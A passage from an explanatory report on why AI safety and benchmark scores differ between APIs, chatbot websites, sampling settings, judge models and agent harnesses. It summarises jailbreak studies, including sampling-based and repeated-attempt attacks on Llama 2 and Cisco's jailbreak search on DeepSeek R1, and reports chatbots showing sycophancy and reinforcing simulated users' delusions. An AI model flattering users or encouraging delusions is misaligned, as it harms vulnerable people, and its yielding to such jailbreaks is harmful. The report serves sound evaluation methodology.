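| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 94.0% (4) | 91.0% (5) | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% (5) | 90.8% (6) | 1 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% (6) | 93.9% (1) | 25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% (7) | 84.0% (7) | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 30, so ρ = 1 − 180/336 = 0.46. Almost all of the disagreement comes from GPT 5.3 Instant, which rises from sixth place to first, passing GPT 5.4 Thinking. The other systems keep their order. A buyer choosing the less biased of the two GPT models would pick GPT 5.4 Thinking from the API scores and GPT 5.3 Instant from the website scores.

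Across the nine benchmarks the correlation averaged 0.52, but it ranged from 0.07 on GSM8K to 0.96 on TruthfulQA and AA-Omniscience. It was low mainly where the systems had almost the same score. On MMLU, for example, they all scored between about 92 and 96 percent, so a few questions could change their order. The 0.52 average is therefore a reason for caution about rankings with narrow margins. Where the systems differed widely, as on AA-Omniscience, the API ranking carried over well. Correlating two sets of API runs would show how much of the reordering is ordinary noise.

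The products were also less consistent than the API. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9 percent of the time through the API and 94.8 percent on the website. The worst case was GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, where this agreement fell from 95.9 to 77.5 percent and accuracy fell from 94.0 to 75.0 percent. Less thinking on the website alone wouldn't explain the result, because GPT 5.4 scored 85.4 percent through the API with reasoning switched off.

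Wang and colleagues write that switching from the API to the website can lower scores as much as downgrading a full model version. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because their figure for a version change is the average difference between GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 run without reasoning, 4.5 points, ignoring direction. The newer model scored lower on eight of the nine benchmarks, so the figure measures how far scores move between two neighbouring versions, not how much an upgrade improves them.

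### Imitating the product through the API

If the hidden system prompt caused the gap, a tester could reproduce the product's score by adding the prompt to the API request. Wang and colleagues tried this on five systems with publicly circulated system prompts. The average gap, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Averaging their 45 published differences directly gives 3.8 points before and 4.2 after, so they presumably calculated their figures another way, but the gap remained under either calculation. The prompts did bring the agreement between repeated runs closer to the website's lower level.

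An unchanged average could suggest that the system prompts did nothing. The scores on the sycophancy test show otherwise:

| System | API | API with system prompt | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |

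The added prompt closed most of the gap for GPT 5.4 Thinking. It moved Gemini's score in the right direction but much too far, and Claude Opus's score in the wrong direction. The circulated texts may have been incomplete or out of date, or another layer of the product may have offset their effect. Haiku, which had the largest gap, was not among the five systems, so its result remains unexplained.

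Wang and colleagues also varied temperature, top_p and reasoning effort on four models. Only one of 16 comparisons showed a significant effect, with GPT 5.4's HellaSwag scores varying by 2.2 points across effort levels. They tested only HellaSwag and BBQ, where the gaps were modest, with three runs per setting, so reasoning effort might still account for the large gaps on WinoGrande and AITA.

The study's most important limitation is that nobody outside the companies can confirm that the website and the API ran the same checkpoint, or saved version of the model's weights. If the website used a compressed or differently trained version, part of the gap would come from differences between the two models rather than from the layers around them. The study also used only one subscription level for each company and mostly short exam questions, which are unlike the way people talk to a chatbot.

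Wang and colleagues also did not test whether the systems refuse harmful requests. Their scoring leaves out refusals, which made little difference here because 99.9 percent of replies contained a usable answer. A gap in mathematics or even in sycophancy is weak evidence about which route would give more help to someone planning an attack. The product's extra filters could lower its attack success rate, but its extra instructions and tools could raise it.

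### Moderation on the website and through the API

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, came closer to answering that question. In October 2025 they sent 100 provocative statements and questions, on subjects such as religion, hate speech and crime, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both routes. Evaluators then judged which reply in each pair was more moderated, meaning more restricted or filtered. The table gives the number of pairs out of 100.

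| Evaluator | Gemini: API more moderated | Gemini: website more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated | ChatGPT: website more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human raters, working together | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 18 | 13 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 42 | 5 | 78 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites consistently moderate more. All three evaluators' judgments lean that way, but the strength of the evidence varies widely between them. The human raters saw a difference in only ten Gemini pairs and four ChatGPT pairs, and splits of 6 to 4 and 3 to 1 could easily be chance. Even GPT-4o's split of 18 to 9 would come up about one time in eight if the two routes were equally strict. Claude's counts are far too lopsided to be chance, but on ChatGPT's replies Claude's judgments matched the humans' only 14 percent of the time.

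A separate classifier, applied to each reply individually, labelled 86 percent of ChatGPT's website replies as moderated, against 26 percent of replies from the API. For Gemini, the difference was in the opposite direction, with 78 percent of website replies and 89 percent of API replies labelled as moderated.

Length may have influenced the evaluators. ChatGPT's website replies were about twice as long as its API replies, while Gemini's were shorter on the website. A longer reply has more room for warnings, which an evaluator might count as moderation even if the reply also gives more information.

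The experiment also contains the mismatch described above. Lipphardt and colleagues wanted to give both routes the same short instruction to act as an expert at responding to statements. They sent it to the API as a system prompt, but the website has no field for one, so there they put it at the start of the user's message. This difference in role could account for some of the difference in results.

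A model may be more cautious through its API than in the product built on it. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave seven models psychological questionnaires through both the API and the website, and the API versions scored lower on hostility. Questionnaire answers are weak evidence of how a model treats people, but extra safeguards on the website would be expected to produce the opposite result.

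### Long conversations about delusions

Kirgis and colleagues studied the risk that a chatbot will encourage a user's delusions over many turns. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, 14 for each combination of model (GPT-4o or GPT-5) and route (the API or ChatGPT's website). Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who began with an idea about, for example, secret signals or a vaccine conspiracy. For the website conversations, research assistants copied every message between Kimi K2 and ChatGPT by hand.

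Two research assistants graded each reply for four harmful and four protective behaviours, giving each instance a strength from 1 to 3. One reply could contain several instances. For a behaviour b, the mean intensity is

s̄_b = (1/C) Σ_c (1/T) Σ_t s_(b,t,c),

where s_(b,t,c) is the total strength of that behaviour in turn t of conversation c, T is the 20 turns and C the 14 conversations.

| Mean intensity per turn | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
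|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing a delusion | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |
| Pushing back | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

GPT-4o looked much worse through the API than on the website. It hardly ever suggested outside help through the API, but did so about 40 times as often on the website. GPT-5 looked slightly better through the API, although with 14 conversations in each group, the difference in harmful behaviour is well within the margin of error.

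GPT-5 behaved better than GPT-4o both through the API and on the website. Harmful behaviour fell by 85 percent between the two models when tested through the API, but by only 69 percent on the website. A single correction for "API versus product" would not have helped, because GPT-4o's score needed lowering while GPT-5's needed little change.

According to OpenAI's documentation, the GPT-5 API endpoint in this test points to the version ChatGPT was then using. Kirgis and colleagues therefore assumed that the underlying models were the same, but could not check. The router could explain part of GPT-4o's better behaviour on the website if it passed some of the more alarming messages to another model. Hidden instructions could also explain it. The gap in delusion reinforcement and escalation was widest at the start and had closed after about the fifteenth turn, perhaps because those instructions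 lose influence as a conversation grows.

The two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across individual behaviours, but Kirgis and colleagues got the same main results with either grader. The simulated user may also be more easily led than most real people. All the website chats used ChatGPT's temporary mode, which keeps conversations separate, so the study couldn't test whether memory of earlier chats makes matters worse.

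Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with mid-August results from a related benchmark, SpiralBench, on the same GPT-5 endpoint. On the same 14 opening prompts, with GPT-5 as the judge both times, harmful behaviours outweighed protective ones roughly tenfold in August, but the ratio had reversed by October. For GPT-5, the month of the test mattered far more than the choice between API and website.

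## When safety scores from different systems can be compared

If one system was tested without its temperature setting, another without its system prompt and a third without its reasoning, the ranking people read from a table of attack success rates may reflect those omissions more than the systems themselves. Chouldechova and colleagues start from an analogy with medicine and set out conditions under which such a comparison is valid.

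In their imaginary trial, 65 percent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40 percent on the standard one. Doctors care about these figures because they estimate survival among all the patients who might get each treatment. Statisticians call the quantity a study is meant to estimate its estimand. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one, the estimands would differ, and adding more patients would not make the comparison fair.

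### What an attack success rate estimates

The estimand in a safety test is α, the probability that an attack of a given kind gets a harmful reply from the system. To define α, a tester has to decide what counts as a harmful reply, which harmful requests attackers are likely to make, and what conditions attackers work under, including how many attempts they get.

Two attack success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the two values of α. Measurement validity means that each score accurately measures its own α. An interface mismatch can violate either condition. If an adapter drops the temperature for one system, the scores estimate probabilities under different settings, which threatens coherence. Measurement validity fails if an adapter loses the text of a harmful reply before the judge reads it, because the score is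 then wrong even for that system alone.

Safety scores can be invalid even with perfect adapters, because the test prompts may be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" political requests from an earlier study, which had reported attack success rates above 80 percent in that category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Answering would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy at the time for only one of the ten. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable.

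Giving every system the same test is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary to make scores comparable. If a developer trains a new model on the test's questions, the test no longer measures the same thing for the old and new versions. On the other hand, a test of toxic speech in Canada needs one definition of toxicity but different prompts in English and French. Similarly, Gemma 3 has no system role, so an adapter that puts the system prompt in the user's message may be making a fair translation, depending on what the tester wants to know.

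### Splitting the gap in two

Let φ be the settings for system A and φ′ the settings for system B. The gap between their true rates is then

α_A(φ) − α_B(φ′) = [α_A(φ) − α_B(φ)] + [α_B(φ) − α_B(φ′)].

The first bracket is a difference between systems under the same settings. The second is a difference between settings for the same system.

Say that A complies with 12 percent of harmful requests at temperature 0. A gateway drops the temperature for B, which runs at 1 and complies with 20 percent. A looks safer by 8 points. But if B would have complied with only 10 percent at temperature 0, the gap splits into

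12 − 20 = (12 − 10) + (10 − 20) = 2 − 10.

At temperature 0, B is safer by 2 points, and the dropped temperature setting accounts for the rest of the difference in scores. The tester could find this out by sending B's requests through a route that keeps the setting.

The gap can also be split by moving A to B's settings. If A complies with 15 percent at temperature 1, then

12 − 20 = (12 − 15) + (15 − 20) = −3 − 5.

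Now A is safer by 5 points. Both calculations are correct, because B is safer at temperature 0 and A is safer at temperature 1. The tester has to decide which temperature matters.

Often the tester has no such choice. GPT-6 Astra rejects a temperature setting at every effort level, so it has no rate at temperature 0. With GPT-6 Astra as B, the first bracket is therefore undefined. The tester can instead run A under B's settings, if A accepts them and B's provider has disclosed them. This usually works when A is an open model on the tester's own server. When both systems are closed and their settings don't overlap, the tester can only compare results obtained under different conditions.

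An estimate of the second bracket from one system can't reliably correct the score of another. For example, in *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025), which tests models that use outside tools, adding a safety prompt lowered the attack success rate for seven of nine proprietary models but raised it for all four open ones. A correction based on the proprietary models would often have had the wrong sign for the open ones.

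The effect of temperature is no more predictable. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that attacks on two models with its defence generally succeeded more often as the temperature rose. On WildJailbreak, the attack success rate climbed sharply above a temperature of 0.8. By contrast, Larsen's small models, described earlier, complied least at temperature 1.

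### One attempt or forty-nine

The number of attempts also changes the quantity being estimated, and its effect depends on temperature. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2023 study of Llama 2 13B Chat that compared two attacks. One added a machine-written suffix to each request and succeeded 31 percent of the time. The other, called generation exploitation, changed only the sampling settings and succeeded 89 percent of the time.

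The suffix attack got one reply per request. Generation exploitation got eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. If a single reply has only a 1 percent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

So the 58-point difference could have come entirely from the extra attempts.

To measure the effect of the settings themselves, the researchers sent the same 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models and took 49 replies to each request under each setting, including added temperatures of 1.5 and 2. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the success rate on one attempt stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. The 7-billion-parameter model also became noticeably more vulnerable on a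 single attempt at higher temperatures.

An average can stay the same even when the results for individual requests change a lot. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to get a harmful reply, while others went from almost no chance of one to a small chance. These changes cancelled out in the average when each request was tried once, but not when it was tried 49 times.

One hypothetical system always complies with the same fifth of the requests and never with the rest. Another has a 0.2 chance of complying with any request on each attempt, so its success rate over K attempts is 1 − 0.8ᴷ.

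| Attempts per request | Always fails on the same fifth | Fails on any request with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 49 | 0.20 | more than 0.99 |

A model at temperature 0 resembles the system in the middle column, because repeated attempts give nearly the same reply. If an adapter drops the temperature setting, the model may behave more like the system in the right-hand column. A test with one attempt per request might not reveal the change, but one that makes repeated attempts could make the model look several times less safe.

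Simply repeating a request can rival a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another study and sent each one 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat at temperature 2. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one reply was harmful. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88 percent, though with a different judge.

The relevant rate depends on the threat. The one-attempt rate is closer to what a curious user encounters. The rate over many attempts is more relevant for a determined attacker, who can keep regenerating the response unless the service restricts the account first.

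Attackers can also continue the conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco researchers Conley and Chang (2026) found that closed models ranked differently when tested with both single-turn and multi-turn attacks than when tested with either kind alone. A system that accepts only one message at a time can have a single-turn score, but there may be no multi-turn score to estimate.

### When the judge makes different mistakes

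Even with identical settings, a score can be wrong because the judge is. A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that it marks as harmful. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly marks as harmful. With one attempt per request, the expected attack success rate is

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both comply half the time, scored by a judge that is right about 80 percent of each system's replies. The systems' expected scores still differ, at 0.46 and 0.60. The table adds the error rates these figures imply.

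| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful replies | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Expected attack success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge undercounts harmful replies from system A, where it misses more of them than it flags by mistake, and overcounts them for system B, where mistaken flags outnumber misses. Reporting only the judge's overall accuracy would hide this difference.

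If a tester knows the error rates for each system, rearranging the formula gives a correction:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For A this is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for B it is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5. Dividing by 0.60 also makes any sampling error in the score about 1.7 times as large. The tester also needs people to label a sample of replies from every system. Jailbreak studies rarely report a judge's performance separately for each system.

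Changing the judge can reverse a safety ranking. In a 2024 study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, Haiku's rate was 64 percent and Sonnet's was 36 percent.

Interface settings can affect the judge as well as the system. HarmBench reports that attack success rates fell as models wrote longer replies. Extra text at the end of a harmful reply seldom makes it harmless, so a more likely explanation is that the judge's errors change with length. If so, two systems with different effective token limits could get different scores for the same underlying behaviour.

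The language of a test also affects how often judge models agree with humans. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government AI institutes from several countries compared human labels of AI agents' behaviour with those of two judge models. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The judges were usually too lenient, but both were stricter than the humans on Mandarin Chinese.

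### Three ways to choose the settings

Since settings affect scores, a tester needs a policy for choosing them. There are three common ones.

| Policy | Question it answers | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Send every system the same request | How do the systems differ under these particular conditions? | The conditions may suit one system better, or be unavailable on another |
| Use the settings recommended for each system | How does each system behave when someone sets it up well? | Someone has to decide what "well" means |
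| Test each system as deployed | What will a user or attacker encounter? | The score mixes the model with everything around it |

The same-request policy is the usual choice in academic work. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) used it to compare companies' models. Models on the researchers' own machines always chose the most likely token, while models behind APIs ran at a temperature of 0.000001. Every model got a neutral system prompt unless its provider required another. When a commercial API had no fully deterministic mode, the researchers accepted the closest approximation.

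The policy is simple and leaves testers little room to favour a system, but it controls only the request, not how the system handles it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also objects to temperature 0, the standard setting in many safety tests. Always taking the most likely token hides harmful replies that are less likely but still possible. Two models could both score zero at temperature 0 but differ a great deal in ordinary use.

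The case for recommended settings comes from capability testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, published guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance builds on a January 2026 draft that NIST, the US standards agency, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to the guidance, scoring should always be the same for every model, but whether prompts and settings should match depends on the aim. If a prompt works badly on a model, the result is little evidence of what that model could do with a better prompt.

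When each model gets its own prompt, testers may put more effort into some models than others. Under the guidance, testers should therefore tune prompts on one part of the test, typically 70 to 80 percent of the items, report scores only on the rest, and record what they tried and rejected. The comparison will still be lopsided if a tester spends a week on one model and an hour on another.

The guidance doesn't cover adversarial safety testing, where it is harder to apply. On a mathematics test, good settings produce more correct answers. On a safety test, a developer might recommend the settings that produce the most refusals, while someone worried about misuse would look for those that produce the most harmful replies. Both choices are reasonable, but they estimate different things. Recommended settings work best as a safety policy when customers use them, and a developer's recommendation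 is weak evidence that they do.

Testing each system as deployed means testers don't have to guess what customers use. The guidance calls for test conditions close to those of real use, and also asks testers to document whether safeguards were on or off. The drawback is that nobody can tell which component produced the score. A product with a mediocre model and a strict filter could get the same score as one with a well-trained model and no filter, and its score could change suddenly if the company changed the filter. As the comparisons of chatbot websites with their APIs showed, a deployed product's score is also of little use for judging other products built on the same model.

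This policy is hard to apply to open models, because they have no single deployment to measure. The fairest deployment to test for an ordinary customer is the wrong one for a regulator worried about what a criminal could do with the weights.

The right test settings depend on the purpose of the comparison. A buyer choosing a support assistant should compare scores for the systems as deployed. A researcher studying whether a new training method reduces compliance needs matched settings, because deployed scores would also reflect changes to the product. A test for misuse of open weights should use whatever settings serve the attacker best. A score can mislead readers who use it to answer a different question from the one its settings suit.

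### Agents and the software around them

Matched conditions are even harder to define for agents. The agent harness, which controls the model's input and runs its tools, can matter more than the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often true on long tasks when the models are about equally capable.

They cite Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a software-repair benchmark, with a standard agent harness and 55.4 percent with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The top six models differed by only 4.9 points with the standard harness. Public results like these come from teams with different budgets and methods, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment in which three models attempted 100 software-repair tasks twice with each of three agent harnesses.

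| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The minimal version did nothing to recover from errors. The improved one compressed the conversation and retried failed tool calls, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. Each model did best with a different version: GPT-5.4 with the minimal one, Kimi K2.6 with the improved one and GLM-5.1 with the full one.

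Zhang and colleagues calculated the variance of each model's scores across the three harnesses, which averaged 18.48, and the variance of each harness's scores across the three models, which averaged 2.37. The ratio is 7.8. They also compared every pair of models under every pair of harnesses, and in six of the nine cases the models' order reversed from one harness to the other.

The ratio partly reflects the study's design. The researchers chose models with similar scores on a public leaderboard and harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate, so the harnesses had more room to differ than the models did. They don't claim that 7.8 applies elsewhere. Three of the six reversals are also shaky, because they depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one solved attempt out of 200. The evidence is much stronger for the rise from the minimal to the full version, which was between 8.5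 and 13 points for every model, than for the reversals.

The experiment measured programming, and safety scores might be affected less or more. Some evidence suggests that small changes to an agent's software can be harmless. In a cybersecurity test described by Seah and colleagues, neither rewording the agent's prompt nor removing one of its tools had a significant effect. But the two main tools, for running Bash commands and Python scripts, could do much of the same work, so losing either one had little effect. Losing error recovery or half the conversation history is a bigger change.

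Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. In one, every model uses the same disclosed agent harness, and the ranking holds only for that harness. In the other, testers run at least two models under at least two harnesses and report how the results vary. The second design gives a tester all four of the rates needed to split the gap both ways:

| | Settings φ | Settings φ′ |
|---|---|---|
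| System A | α_A(φ) | α_A(φ′) |
| System B | α_B(φ) | α_B(φ′) |

If system A scores better than system B under both settings, switching between them doesn't change the ranking. If A scores better under one setting and B under the other, there is no overall winner. If a system can't run under one of the settings, its score for that setting is missing, and statistics can't supply it.

Some critics object that separating the model from its agent harness is artificial, because customers use them together. That is a good argument for testing deployed agents as a whole, but it doesn't justify a leaderboard that lists only the models' names.

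### Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1

In January 2025, Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek R1 and several other models on 50 requests from HarmBench. An algorithm searched for jailbreaks, and the attack success rate was the share of requests for which it found one. R1's rate was 100 percent. Fortune (2025) reported a rate of 26 percent for OpenAI's o1-preview, the other reasoning model in the test, and SecurityWeek reported rates from 36 to 96 percent for the remaining models.

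Cisco's post says the researchers sampled the target models at temperature 0 for reproducibility. It doesn't explain how they set the temperature on o1-preview, or which company's servers ran R1. OpenAI's current reasoning models reject a temperature setting while reasoning, and DeepSeek's API now ignores one in thinking mode, so the same request could have produced different effective settings.

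The comparison would be unfair to R1 only if R1 sampled at random while o1-preview ran at temperature 0. The metric counts a request as a failure if the search finds any jailbreak, so randomness probably helps the attacker, as it did with 49 attempts on Llama 2. If o1-preview ran at a temperature above 0, its score of 26 percent is, if anything, too high. If both models ignored the setting, neither had the advantage of a fixed temperature of 0.

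Chance can't explain the gap between R1 and o1-preview either. A standard 95 percent interval runs from about 16 to 40 percent for o1-preview, where 13 of 50 attacks succeeded, and starts at about 93 percent for R1, where all 50 did. R1 was almost certainly easier to jailbreak than o1-preview under the test conditions. But the model at 96 percent differed from R1 by only two requests, and a small change in settings, judging or luck could have reversed their order. That makes R1's place as "the only model with a 100 percent attack success rate" a weak finding.

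Cisco suggests that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised R1's safety, but the scores can't support that explanation. R1 and o1-preview differ in their training data, their developers' priorities and possibly the filters around them, and the test didn't vary any of these separately.

A larger comparison by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) offers some evidence about the role of filters. According to NIST, which houses the center, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. With public jailbreak prompts, the DeepSeek models complied with harmful requests in 95 to 100 percent of tests and the US models in 5 to 12 percent, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

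GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed, so filters on the companies' services could explain their low rates. gpt-oss has public weights, as DeepSeek's models do, so anyone can run it without OpenAI's filters. If gpt-oss was among the US models in the 5 to 12 percent range, filters on closed services can't account for the whole difference. Including an open model from each side is a simple control when comparing open and closed systems.

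### What government institutes found

In the government institutes' first joint test, in late 2024, teams from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore all tested Llama 3.1 405B. In the notation above, A and B were the same model, so the first bracket was zero and any difference in scores beyond chance came from the conditions.

On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, the US, UK and Singapore scores initially differed by more than 5 percentage points. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that the teams shared their code and logs and found two causes: how the software extracted the answer from each reply, and how many tokens the model could use for reasoning. After the fix, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent, close to the UK's 94.8 and the US's 96.4.

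The teams got a wider spread on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions.

| Institute | Approach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Four worked examples, basic instructions | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | No examples, basic instructions | 73.3 |
| United States | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions | 82.7 |

The US team had deliberately spent more time improving its prompt, so there was no bug to fix. If each institute had tested a different country's model, a 9-point gap would have looked like a difference between the models.

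By the third joint test, the institutes were studying settings directly, but they still overlooked a difference in sampling settings between two open models. Both models ran the cybersecurity tasks at the same range of temperatures. Higher temperatures significantly lowered Model E's success rate but did not affect Model F's. Seah and colleagues think other sampling settings explain the difference. Model E ran with top_p at 1 and no top_k, so it could choose any token. Model F ran with top_p at 0.95 and top_k at 64, which excluded the least likely tokens at every temperature and made its sampling less random than Model E's at the same temperature.

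Even with matched settings, the exercise's safety scores would be hard to compare because they mix safety with competence. Agents using one model passed an average of 46 percent of tasks across languages, and agents using a smaller model passed 23 percent. But an agent could fail an ambiguous but innocent task because it was unable to use its tools properly. Failures to carry out innocent tasks were common, at about 30 percent in English. The smaller model may have been less safe, less competent or both, and a single pass rate can't distinguish these. The institutes warned against relying on exact figures and recommended separate pass rates for each kind of risk.

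### When a mismatch does no harm

Many mismatches have no practical effect, and a tester can sometimes show this by changing the setting. In the cybersecurity tests, Model E ran out of tokens in about 81 percent of its failed attempts on the harder benchmark. But when the institutes doubled the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, its success rate barely changed, because the model had been using its tokens on approaches that didn't work. A comparison with a system that had the higher limit would therefore have been fair to Model E. The token limit did matter on GSM8K, where it helped produce a gap of several points, so a setting that is harmless on one test may not be harmless on another.

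In a similar check on agent safety, South Korea's institute ran one model five times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1 and found no significant difference in its pass rate. Losing the temperature setting would probably not have mattered much for that model on that test. The check could still have missed an effect of a few points, which could decide a close ranking.

A mismatch also does little harm when the gap is much larger than anything it could cause. If changing B's settings could move its true rate by at most δ (delta), then A and B keep their order whenever

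|α_A(φ) − α_B(φ′)| > δ.

In the CAISI comparison, at least 83 points separated the DeepSeek models from the US ones. A system prompt that moved refusals by 5 points, as a change of wording did in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, would be too small to matter there. Choosing δ is difficult. It should come from experiments on the same system, or at least from tests with the same number of attempts, since a temperature setting that has no effect on one attempt can have a very large effect over 49. If B can't run under φ, the tester can only measure how much B's rate varies across the settings it accepts.

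Sometimes knowing the direction of the error is enough to compare two systems. If the mismatch makes B look safer than it is, and B still scores worse than A, correcting the mismatch would widen the gap. This was the argument for trusting Cisco's result on o1-preview. The argument requires evidence of the error's direction, and for system prompts that direction varies between models.

A mismatch between systems may cancel out when scores are compared within each system. The main claims in *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* concern how much better one kind of attack works than another on the same model. If an unavailable setting shifts both attacks' scores by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same. The researchers give this as a reason not to worry about APIs that lack a deterministic mode. It is a good reason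 but not a guarantee, because a setting can affect one attack more than another. For example, in the temperature experiment on defended models, the sharp rise above 0.8 was most evident on WildJailbreak.

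## Finding and reporting mismatches

A tester can find a mismatch before the run by reading the system's description of itself or sending it a few probe requests. Mismatches can also show up in errors and warnings during the run, or in the logs afterwards.

### Declaring what a system accepts

The easiest check is to compare the capabilities a test requires with those listed for the system. In ModelGauge, an adapter's author lists each system's capabilities, such as accepting plain text or accepting a chat, and a harness can read the list before it sends any prompts. But those two capabilities describe only the form of the prompt, so a system that ignores the temperature setting can have the same list as one that applies it. The tutorial's section on capabilities still contains only the words "Coming soon!", so it doesn't explain what should happen when a test and a system don't match.

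An adapter author's list also goes out of date when the provider changes the model, and the provider is better placed to keep one current. In October 2026 Anthropic added several fields to its Models API, which lists the company's models. Software can now look up whether a model accepts requests to turn off all thinking or only the thinking before the answer, and whether it supports the web search and code execution tools. A harness could therefore detect before the run that Claude Opus 5.5 always thinks.

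The fields still need careful reading. Two of them are named "code_execution". One shows whether the model accepts the code execution tool, and the other shows whether code can call the request's other tools. Some limits don't fit a yes-or-no field. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 lets a developer turn off thinking before the answer only at high effort or below. Support can also depend on the route. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects an older computer-use tool everywhere except on Amazon Bedrock.

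Declarations also can't list faults that the provider doesn't know about. Microsoft Azure ran every gpt-oss-120b request at medium effort because of outdated software, and a declaration would presumably have listed adjustable effort as supported.

### Stop, warn or continue

If a test requests a temperature of 0 from a system that has no temperature setting, the harness can stop, continue with a warning, or continue silently.

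Stopping ensures that nobody publishes a score from the wrong conditions, but it leaves results missing. If eight tests in a suite of 20 request a temperature of 0, and six of the 10 systems tested reject it, a strict harness leaves 48 of the 200 results blank. In late 2026 the blanks would fall mostly on the newest commercial reasoning models, which many readers want to see. An average over the remaining 12 tests would not be comparable with an average over all 20.

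A warning keeps the coverage and lets the tester decide later what to do with the result. But it helps only if the people who read the score see it, and the person who copies the final percentage into a table will probably not see a line in a terminal.

Dropping a field without warning is easiest to justify when the field makes no difference, such as a requested temperature of 1 on a model that runs at 1 anyway. If a harness warned about every such field, the important warnings would be easy to miss. In a product, dropping fields silently also lets old software keep working after a model change. But a harness can log harmless drops without bothering anyone, so a tester gains little from having no record.

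Whether the harness should stop or only warn depends more on the test than on the field. If the system under test has no separate system role, the harness should stop a test of whether users can override the system prompt, but it can usually go ahead with a test of plain harmful requests. The test's author knows which fields affect the result and could mark each field as required or preferred. The harness would then stop if it couldn't deliver a required field and warn if it couldn't deliver a preferred one.

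### LangWatch's rules

LangWatch, whose gateway forwards requests to many providers, has published a policy of this kind. For Claude and Gemini models, the gateway builds the native request itself and treats each field in one of three ways.

| Treatment | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped | The provider has an equivalent field | The gateway translates the value |
| Dropped | The field only tunes the reply, and the provider has no equivalent | The request continues, and the gateway reports the drop |
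| Refused | Leaving out the field would change what the request asks for | The request fails with an error that gives the field and the reason |

In strict mode, the gateway refuses any request containing a field it would otherwise drop. Without strict mode, it lists the dropped fields in the response body, a header and the trace, which operators use to follow a request through their software. The list comes with each response, so a harness can save it with the score.

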